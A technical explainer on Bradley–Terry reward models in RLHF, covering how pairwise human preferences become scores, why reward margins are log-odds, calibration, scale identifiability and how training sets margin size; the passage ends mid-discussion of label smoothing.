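# The scale of Bradley–Terry rewards and what reward margins mean

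## How comparisons become scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers of AI chatbots use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare tens of thousands of responses, and the network learns to predict their choices. It can then score responses that nobody has read. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well.

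A single score, say 7.2, means nothing on its own. The informative quantity is the reward margin, Δ, which is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Practitioners often use the margin to measure how much better one response is than the other. Whether this is justified depends on how the scores are produced, a process that starts with people choosing between two responses.

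### Collecting comparisons

An item of preference data usually consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version of the procedure at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model. At each turn they saw two possible responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. For a separate dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round yielded 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The labels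 were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Such a label is relative. Lambert notes that the chosen response need not be correct or even good, since both responses may be wrong and one merely less so. Developers use language models as well as people to compare responses, and in mathematics they can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

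Many interfaces also ask for a strength rating, which is how much better the preferred response is. A typical seven-point scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) through 0 (about the same) to 3 (the second is much better), with "better" and "slightly better" in between. Other projects use five points, or eight points with no tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, has seven values even though its annotators could not choose 0. Three to five people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed best and rounded the result, so a 0 appears where slight preferences in opposite directions cancel. They left those pairs out of reward model training.

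Different groups of annotators may use the same words differently. In the same dataset, ratings for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" in one direction or the other, while ratings for multilingual prompts cluster around 0. One vendor supplied the annotators for the general, science and coding prompts, and another supplied those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors' habits explain the difference, but they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality.

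Most developers then discard the strength rating and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Bai and colleagues used the rating only to drop comparisons with the weakest rating, and weighted the rest equally. Some training losses use the rating, but the standard one doesn't.

### From language model to reward model

A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace that last layer with a linear layer that has a single output. The network processes the prompt followed by the response, and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the final token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size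 range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for reward models.

During training, the network scores the two responses in a pair separately, using the same weights, and only the difference between the scores enters the loss. After training, it can score a single response, so its output looks like a grade, although annotators in the standard setup only compare responses.

### The Bradley–Terry model

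*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the link between scores and choices to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Zermelo gave each player in a tournament a positive playing strength and set the probability that one player beats another to the first player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 with probability 3/4.

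Scores that can take any value, negative ones included, are more convenient than strengths that must be positive. So write each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the first term:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the tournament version, each player has a separate strength, estimated from match results. A reward model replaces these separate strengths with one function applied to all prompts and responses, so it can score a response that appeared in no comparison.

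The formula also runs backwards. If p = σ(Δ), then 1 − p = e^(−Δ)/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Dividing one by the other gives p/(1 − p) = e^Δ, and therefore

Δ = log(p/(1 − p))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward margin over B is the log-odds that a judge prefers A to B. Each additional unit of margin multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7.

| Margin Δ | Probability of preferring A | Odds | Loss if the annotator chose A |
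|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 55 to 1 | 0.02 |

The probabilities flatten out quickly. Going from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points; going from 2 to 4 adds only 10.

The last column shows the training loss. For each comparison, let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is

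−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of this quantity over the dataset. A margin of 4 in the wrong direction costs 4.02, about two hundred times as much as a margin of 4 in the right direction. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so pairs in the wrong order drive most of the learning and pairs that the model already separates widely contribute little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is exact. Because only differences enter, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

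Any two responses have some log-odds of preference, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from that general quantity. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case that makes a fairly strong assumption, that the log-odds for every pair equal one response's score minus the other's. Margins must then add up. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the two margins of 1 sum to 2, and the model predicts that judges prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real judges may prefer A to C more or less often than that. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, which the model has to fit with nine free numbers. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. The case for the model is mainly practical. It gives a simple loss, and Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

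### Uses of the scores

Some uses of a reward model depend only on which response scores higher, while others also depend on the margin between the scores.

Most tests of reward models test ranking, which does not depend on the scale of the rewards. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives the model one correct response and three incorrect ones and counts how often the correct one scores highest. Multiplying every margin by ten would not change the result. One part of the benchmark, which does use margins, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the mark there depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. This compares margins only with other margins for the same prompt, so multiplying them all by the same factor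 would not change the result either.

Best-of-n sampling also uses only the order of the scores. The developer samples n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues collected part of their data this way, most often with n = 16.

Reinforcement learning is different. The language model in training, called the policy, is adjusted to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

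where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting policy, and β sets the price of moving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that chases the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The formula trades score against distance, so the size of the scores matters. Doubling all of them has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

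The size of the differences between scores also affects how fast the policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy improves slowly when reward variance, the spread of scores over the responses it is likely to produce, is small, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses. A reward model that orders every pair correctly but scores the responses close together can therefore improve the policy more slowly than a less accurate one that separates them. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies the variance by c², so a large variance could just reflect a large scale. Razin and colleagues normalised the scores in their experiments for this reason, as practitioners commonly do. Normalising removes differences in overall scale between reward models, but if one pair has twice the margin of another, it still does afterwards.

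Data filters can use either the sign of the reward margin or its size. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran a reward model over several open preference datasets and found that, in most task categories, the "rejected" response scored higher in a non-negligible share of pairs. Discarding those pairs uses only the sign. *Less is More* (2025) proposes a rule based on size, which gives low priority to any pair with a small margin from any one of several sources. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compared ways of picking the best 40% of a dataset, about 24,000 pairs. Picking the pairs with the largest reward margins could improve the trained model, but the paper's own metric did better on every benchmark.

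Multiplying every margin by the same positive constant does not change which pairs a "top 40%" rule keeps, but it can change which pairs pass a fixed threshold such as "discard everything below 1". Both rules compare margins from different prompts, which the training loss never does. *Less is More* found that margins from a separate reward model correlated only weakly with "implicit" margins, which come from a language model's own probabilities for the two responses. A pair with a large margin by one method may therefore have a small one by the other.

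### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the preference probabilities implied by its margins match the observed preference frequencies. Suppose a model gives margins close to 1 to a thousand pairs that it did not see in training, so the predicted probability is about 0.73. If annotators prefer the higher-scoring response in about 730 of the pairs, the model is calibrated at that margin. If they prefer it in only 620, the model is overconfident, and the margin should have been about 0.5.

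Calibration is separate from accuracy. Doubling every margin of a calibrated model doesn't change its rankings, but the model would then predict an 88 to 12 split on pairs that people decide 73 to 27.

Bai and colleagues ran this check by plotting accuracy against margin and comparing the result with the curve σ(Δ). Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Based on these results, the researchers treated scores and win rates as interchangeable, with one unit of margin equal to about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. They limited this claim to responses like those in the training data, and found that it failed badly once reinforcement learning pushed scores far above the range they had checked.

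A downloaded reward model may be poorly calibrated. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used openly available reward models to produce preference probabilities and corrected these for possible overconfidence before using them. It sorted half of the data into bins by predicted probability and replaced each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin. The corrected probabilities matched people's choices better on both datasets.

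Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward margin of 3 between two responses predicts that judges will prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time, at odds of 20 to 1. Users of reward models often want the margin to show also that this response is much better, that the gap in quality is three times the gap at a margin of 1, or that it equals the gap at a margin of 3 on another prompt. But the annotators mostly supplied only a choice between two texts, which leaves open what the margin measures.

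## What the loss fixes and what it leaves free

The training loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it. Repeated labels for one pair do determine the size of its margin, but that margin doesn't necessarily show how much better one response is. Choices measure utility only relative to noise, a flexible network may be able to rank its whole training set correctly, and human choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula at all.

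### A free offset for every prompt

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Take any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

If every response to a prompt x has the same number c(x) added to its score, the margin Δ between any two of those responses stays the same, and so do the predicted probability σ(Δ) and the loss. Since c(x) can be different for each prompt, a dataset with 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 numbers free, provided that each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. For example, adding 3 to every score for a history question and subtracting 40 from every score for a coding task would not change any of the predictions.

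The same cancellation applies to any constant that the network's last layer adds to its output. The constant enters both scores of a pair, so its gradient is exactly zero. A trained network still outputs particular score levels, but these come from its initial weights and from side effects of learning the margins. The labels don't determine which prompt should have the higher scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on the systems trained with it.

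If an annotator compared a response to prompt x with a response to prompt z, the margin would contain c(x) − c(z), so the loss would depend on the difference between the two prompts' offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues for collecting such comparisons, but annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt.

### Finite and unique scores

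Statisticians worked out what comparisons determine in a simpler setting, where each item in a fixed set has its own score and there is no neural network. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) builds on a condition that Ford published in 1957: however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of every comparison, one must be able to get from any item to any other by following arrows. Such a graph is called "strongly connected".

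The condition can fail in two ways. If nobody has compared the two groups, adding a constant to every score in one group doesn't change the fit. If one group has won every comparison against the other, raising all its scores equally always improves the fit, so no finite scores fit best.

Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, B beats C in three of four, and nobody compares A with C. A and B have each beaten the other at least once, and so have B and C, so the best-fitting margins are finite. They are log 3 = 1.10 for A over B and 1.10 for B over C, which imply 2.20 for A over C. If B instead beats C in all four comparisons, C has no wins, so lowering its score always improves the fit and the estimate diverges to minus infinity.

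Even under Ford's condition, one can add the same constant to every score without changing the margins. A single linear constraint removes this freedom, commonly by setting one item's score to 0 or making all the scores sum to 0. Wu and colleagues show that any constraint of the form "a weighted sum of the scores equals zero" works, as long as the weights don't themselves sum to zero. Requiring r_A − r_B = 0 doesn't work, because adding 5 to every score still satisfies it. The choice among valid constraints doesn't affect the margins, but it affects the uncertainty of the individual scores. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance, and they show in examples that fixing a badly chosen reference item's score at 0 can add that item's uncertainty to the other scores.

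Ford's condition and one constraint on the level give a unique set of scores. This fixes the size of every margin, so the scale needs no second constraint.

The precision of a margin estimate depends on the chains of comparisons that connect the two items. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error by treating each comparison as a wire in an electrical network. The resistance between two items measures how hard their margin is to estimate, and it is low when many short, parallel chains connect them. In the example above, A and C are connected only through B, so the resistance between them is twice that between A and B.

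### One comparison per prompt

Data for ranking chatbots easily satisfy these conditions. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average.

In reward model data, annotators typically compare each response only once, with a single alternative. N responses then yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N. The comparison graph consists of N/2 disconnected pairs, and the winner in each pair has never lost. If every response had its own free score, the best fit would therefore put an infinite margin between the two responses in every pair.

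The shared network supplies what the graph lacks. In the simplest version, which Sun and colleagues trace to Springall in 1973, the score is a weighted sum of measured features. The last layer of a reward model has this form. If h_A and h_B are the hidden states for two responses and w is the list of weights, then

Δ = w · (h_A − h_B)

All comparisons now affect the same weights. Suppose a thousand pairs from a thousand prompts have the same difference in hidden states, and annotators choose the first response in 731 of them. The network has to give all thousand pairs the same margin, and the margin that minimises the loss is 1. This margin is finite and corresponds to the observed frequency, even though annotators labelled each pair only once.

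This works only if pairs that look alike to the network have similar preference probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that, when the true reward function is smooth enough, the error in a network's predicted preference probabilities shrinks to zero as it trains on more comparisons. Their theorem takes the features as given and assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. The guaranteed rate at which the error shrinks also slows as the number of features rises, and hidden states have thousands. The theorem is a reason to expect the method to work with unlimited data, but it is little help in judging how accurate the margins are after 40,000 comparisons.

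### Rescaling changes the loss

Doubling every score changes the loss but not the ranking accuracy. Adding a constant to every score changes neither, and people often wrongly assume that the loss doesn't depend on the scale either.

Suppose judges prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, which is σ(1). If the model assigns the margin Δ, its expected loss per label is

L(Δ) = −0.731 × log σ(Δ) − 0.269 × log σ(−Δ)

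| Margin Δ | Predicted preference for A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.609 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.582 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.665 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.094 |

Doubling the margin from 1 to 2 raises the expected loss from 0.582 to 0.665. When a judge chooses A, the larger margin lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.127. When a judge chooses B, it raises the loss from 1.313 to 2.127, and judges choose B often enough for the increase to outweigh the reduction. The slope of the expected loss L is σ(Δ) − 0.731, so as Δ grows, L falls until the predicted probability σ(Δ) equals the true probability of 0.731, then rises.

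Many repeated noisy labels are therefore needed to fix Δ. With n labels for one pair, the standard error of the estimated margin is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 500 labels when the true margin is 1 and about 5,700 when it is 4, because disagreements are rarer at the larger margin. With only five labels, a four-to-one split gives an estimate of log 4 ≈ 1.39, and a unanimous result gives an infinite one.

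Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in general, the expected loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The constant (0.582 in the example) reflects the unpredictability of the labels, and no model can achieve a lower expected loss. If some set of scores satisfies the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, minimising the expected loss recovers the true probability, and therefore the true log-odds, for every pair that the data cover.

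These are probabilities in the dataset, however the developer produced it. Suppose a developer builds pairs automatically, taking each "chosen" response from a strong language model and each "rejected" one from a weak model, independently of each other. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula then holds exactly, with the score

r(x, y) = log(probability that the strong model writes y / probability that the weak model writes y)

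If the strong model is three times as likely as the weak one to write A, and half as likely to write B, the margin of A over B is log 3 − log 0.5 = log 6, or 1.79. This margin is a correct log-odds for this dataset, but it measures how typical each response is of the strong model rather than the weak one. A phrase the strong model uses more often would therefore raise the score as readily as a correct answer.

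Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the scale of its rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. They therefore tested ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley–Terry training, in an experiment with more than 12,000 runs. Their argument holds for best-of-n sampling but not under a KL penalty, where stretching some margins more than others changes which policy is best.

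### Utility relative to noise

The log-odds of a choice and the difference in utility behind it are separate quantities. Economists who study choices between products or travel routes have long kept them apart. Train (2003), in *Logit*, a chapter of the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, divides the utility that a person obtains from an option into a part that the researcher models and a part that the researcher treats as random. Applied to two responses, the judge's valuations are

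U_A = u_A + s·ε_A and U_B = u_B + s·ε_B

where u is the systematic utility, ε is random, and s is the noise scale. The judge picks the response with the higher U.

Suppose ε_A and ε_B are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like but lopsided curve with P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Let d = (u_A − u_B)/s. The judge picks A when ε_B is below ε_A + d. For a given ε_A, this has probability exp(−z·e^(−d)), where z = e^(−ε_A). The quantity z follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and averaging over it gives

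P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ((u_A − u_B)/s)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with Δ = (u_A − u_B)/s. Train credits Marley with discovering that this kind of noise leads to the formula, and McFadden (1974) with discovering the converse.

A utility difference of 10 with a noise scale of 10 gives Δ = 1, and so does a difference of 1 with a noise scale of 1. In both cases judges choose A 73.1% of the time. More labels cannot distinguish them, because multiplying u and s by ten multiplies both valuations by ten, which leaves every choice unchanged.

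The standard remedy is to set the scale to 1 by convention. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, writes μ for what is here 1/s, notes that the data identify only the product of μ and the utility coefficients, and describes the common practice of setting μ to 1. Bierlaire adds that the scale still exists even though it cannot be identified, which matters when someone applies the model in a particular context. Work on reward models uses the same convention, often without stating it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explicitly lists a noise scale of 1 among the assumptions that reduce its more general model to Bradley–Terry.

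Reward margins are measured relative to noise. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, explains that the coefficients measure effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. With s = 1, the random part of each valuation has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.6, so the noise in the difference between two valuations has a standard deviation of about 1.8. A reward margin of 1 means that the systematic gap is a little over half that standard deviation.

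*The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit-Models* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) explains that two datasets with identical utilities but different amounts of noise give coefficients of different sizes, because the unit of the utility scale is inversely related to the variance of the error. For reward models, hurried annotators would therefore produce smaller margins than careful ones, even if both groups valued the responses identically. The paper also proposes a test that separates a difference in scale from a difference in utilities.

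Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed 31,854 choices from a perception experiment in which the experimenters knew the true differences. Twenty-five people had to say which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. One step of difference between the bars added 0.45 to the log-odds of a correct choice for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. The least sensitive person would therefore get a one-step difference right 61% of the time, and the most sensitive 94%. Bradley–Terry models fitted separately to these two people would give margins that differ sixfold for the same pair of bars.

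Xing also found that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about that size, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Unlike much preference data, the task had a correct answer, so the figures may not apply to annotators who compare chatbot responses.

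The noise in this model can come from differences between annotators as well as from carelessness. Sun and colleagues derive the same formula from annotators who are each completely consistent but have different biases. A pair on which 73% of people always prefer A then has the same margin as a pair on which every person chooses A 73% of the time.

Researchers can also fix the scale by restricting the utilities instead of the noise. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user cares about each of several reward dimensions in *The Missing Coefficients*. They model the log-odds as a weighted sum of reward differences divided by a temperature τ. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with τ = 0.5 predict the same choices as weights of 1.4 and 0.6 with τ = 1. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 rules out the second version, so the choices determine τ. Its value still depends on how the researchers standardised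 the rewards. Finding an absolute utility difference requires information beyond the choices, such as pairs whose utility gap is already known.

If the noise scale is unknown but the same for every prompt, it multiplies all margins by the same factor, so a pair with twice the margin of another still has twice the utility gap. That no longer follows if the noise scale differs between prompts.

### Data that the model can rank perfectly

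In the 73.1% example, a margin of 1 minimises the expected loss, which weights both outcomes by their true proportions. Training minimises the loss on the collected labels, and a pair with one label has only one outcome. If that label favours A, the data for that pair leaves out the 27% of judges who would have chosen B.

In a large enough network, the loss may not limit the scale of the scores. If some setting of the weights ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all the scores by a number greater than 1 increases every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. The average loss is 0.313 when all margins equal 1 and 0.00005 when they all equal 10. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite scale is best, just as no finite score is best for an item that never loses.

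A few ranking errors are enough to make the best margin size finite. Suppose the model ranks 99 of 100 pairs correctly, cannot correct the last one, and gives every pair a margin of the same size. The loss is then lowest when that size is log 99, or about 4.6. With ten errors in 100 pairs, it is log 9, or about 2.2. The scale reflects how many training labels the network fails to fit, which depends on the network's capacity and on how much the judges disagree. When the network can fit them all, the size of the margins depends on how training proceeds and when it stops.

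### When no scores fit the choices

According to Xing, margins can match the log-odds of every pair if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. Otherwise, training still settles on scores, but they are a compromise that depends on how often annotators compared each pair.

A non-logistic link between utility and choice is enough to break the condition. Suppose the noise in the difference between two valuations follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, as in Thurstone's 1927 model, and responses A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B 84.1% of the time and B to C equally often, which is a log-odds of 1.67 for each pair. They prefer A to C 97.7% of the time, a log-odds of 3.76. If the judges compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted margin of A over C is 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.34. If the same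 judges compare only A with C, it is 3.76.

That discrepancy is modest, but Xing constructs a much worse one by letting the judges' attention vary from pair to pair. In Xing's model, the log-odds equal an attention factor specific to the pair times the difference in considered value, which is the value a judge would assign after weighing everything relevant. A fluent answer with a subtle error may be much worse than its rival, but if few judges notice the error, the votes split almost evenly and the Bradley–Terry model treats the pair as a near-tie.

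Xing's example has three responses with considered values of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.4, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. The fitted margin of A over C nevertheless varies sixfold with the choice of comparisons:

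| Pairs that annotators compare | Fitted margin of A over C |
|---|---|
| A with C only | 0.40 |
| All three pairs, equally often | 0.98 |
| A with B, and B with C | 2.40 |

When annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fit also gets the order wrong, putting B at 1.11, A at 0.98 and C at 0. The A–B and B–C comparisons together imply a margin of 2.4 between A and C, while the direct comparison implies 0.4. The fit spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs, which is enough to turn A's narrow lead over B into a deficit.

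Replacing the logistic function with another increasing curve would not help. As Fang and colleagues explain, all the standard models based on score differences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In these models, if judges prefer A to B and B to C at least half the time, they must prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Here they would have to prefer A to C at least 88% of the time, but they do so 60% of the time.

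More data of the same kind would not help either. If each pair can have its own attention factor, values of 100, 1 and 0 fit the three percentages as well as 2, 1 and 0 do, with different factors. The choices then determine only which response in each pair is better, not the size of the gaps. Xing's model also allows for defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats. If each response has a fixed amount of this appeal and attention is constant, the loops still sum to zero, but the fitted score includes both appeal and quality. A dataset can therefore pass the loop test and still give misleading margins.

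Xing looked for inconsistent loops in Chatbot Arena votes, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. Inconsistency around loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds (measured as a weighted sum of squares). In simulations where the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly, the average was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of simulations reached 4.2%. The formula is therefore false for these votes, but the error is small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. The excess was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many prompts and voters, which can create inconsistent loops even if attention never varies. Because the items are whole language models, hidden flaws in individual responses may largely average out, so the formula could fit much worse for the single responses that a reward model scores.

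## How training sets the size of the margins

When a network can rank every training pair correctly, the size of its margins depends on how long it was trained, how large the training steps were, and any other terms the developer added to the loss.

### One pair with one label

If an annotator compares A and B once and chooses A, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). This slope is negative at every Δ, so gradient descent keeps raising the margin, in ever smaller steps.

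To see how fast, treat Δ itself as the number that training adjusts, starting from 0. With learning rate η and small steps, the margin follows

dΔ/dt = η(1 − σ(Δ)) = η/(1 + e^Δ)

where t counts the steps. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating gives

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + ηt

After long training, e^Δ makes up nearly all of the left side, so Δ is close to log(ηt).

| ηt | Margin after one label for A | Predicted preference for A | Loss | Margin if 73.1% of many labels favour A |
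|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds about 2.3 to the margin. Only the product ηt matters, so a learning rate ten times as high has the same effect. All three rows use the same data, a single vote for A, which doesn't show whether 90% or 99.9% of judges would agree. The margins differ between rows because the length of training differs. In the last column, labels for both responses keep arriving, so the slope reaches zero at Δ = 1 and further training no longer changes the margin.

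### Many pairs that the model can separate

In a reward model, all pairs share the same weights, so their margins cannot change independently. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the case where the margin is a weighted sum of fixed features. This matches a reward model in which only the last layer is trained. Each pair then has a fixed difference in hidden states, x = h_chosen − h_rejected, and its margin is w · x. The theorem assumes that no constant is added to this sum, which is exactly true of reward models because constants cancel within a pair.

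If some weights rank every pair correctly, gradient descent with a small enough fixed learning rate gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The length of w grows without limit, like log t, while its direction converges to that of ŵ. As margins grow, each pair's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ), so almost all of the gradient eventually comes from the pairs with the smallest margins. The weights therefore turn towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of w.

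The theorem also determines the relative size of the margins. A pair for which ŵ · x = 1 has a margin of about log t, and a pair for which ŵ · x = 3 has one about three times as large. Each pair has only one label, so the factor of three comes from where the hidden states lie and does not mean that more judges would agree on the second pair than on the first.

Soudry and colleagues prove that the training loss falls like 1/t, while the direction of the weights approaches its limit like 1/log t, which is much slower. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold, but log t only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. This helps explain why a classifier can keep improving after it ranks all its training data correctly, even while its held-out loss rises. As the weights grow, so do the margins of held-out pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and a pair ranked wrongly by a margin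 of 10 has a loss of about 10.

The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* explains why such classifiers work on new data in terms of the direction to which training converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* also treats this direction as the meaningful result of training, because the scale has no limit. A reward model's ranking depends only on the direction, but its predicted probabilities also depend on the scale.

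Developers usually train the whole network, so the hidden states change too. They also usually use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which, as Soudry and colleagues note, tend towards a different direction. The theorem therefore explains why margins tend to grow but cannot predict their size in a real reward model.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured where the growth takes place. They split the margin into three factors:

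Δ = (length of w) × (distance between h_chosen and h_rejected) × (cosine of the angle between w and h_chosen − h_rejected)

In two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, the length of the last layer, w, was still close to its expected starting value of 1 after training, in four runs for each model. The distance between the hidden states of the two responses grew from epoch to epoch (one pass through the data). The distances also became more spread out, with a lengthening tail of pairs very far apart. Margins in these models therefore grew because the network moved the two responses apart.

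### What limits the growth

The simplest way to limit the margins is to stop training, and many developers train reward models for only one epoch. During that epoch, each pair is new to the network. If its margins for some kind of pair have become too large, new labels will contradict its predictions often enough to bring the margins down, as in the last column of the table. From the second epoch on, the network may have memorised individual labels, including mistaken ones. Those labels then no longer contradict its predictions, so the margins can grow again.

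Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained 60 reward models, each for one epoch of 99,926 pairs (3,123 steps). With the standard loss and ordinary labels, the average absolute margin on new pairs was about 1.5, and accuracy was about 75%. All 60 models used the same number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay, so the results do not show how strongly these settings affect margins in practice.

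Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, much as a penalty on their size would. In the one-pair example, adding a penalty of (λ/2)Δ² to the loss keeps the margin finite, and it stops growing where 1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ. The margin therefore depends on λ: it is 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001.

Weight decay may hardly matter in a short run. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.00002. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for such training, weight decay would shrink the weights at each step by at most the product of these two numbers, which adds up to at most about 0.06% over the whole run.

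Label smoothing changes the target. The developer picks a small number m and trains the model as if the chosen response had won with probability 1 − m:

loss = −(1 − m) log σ(Δ) − m log σ(−Δ)

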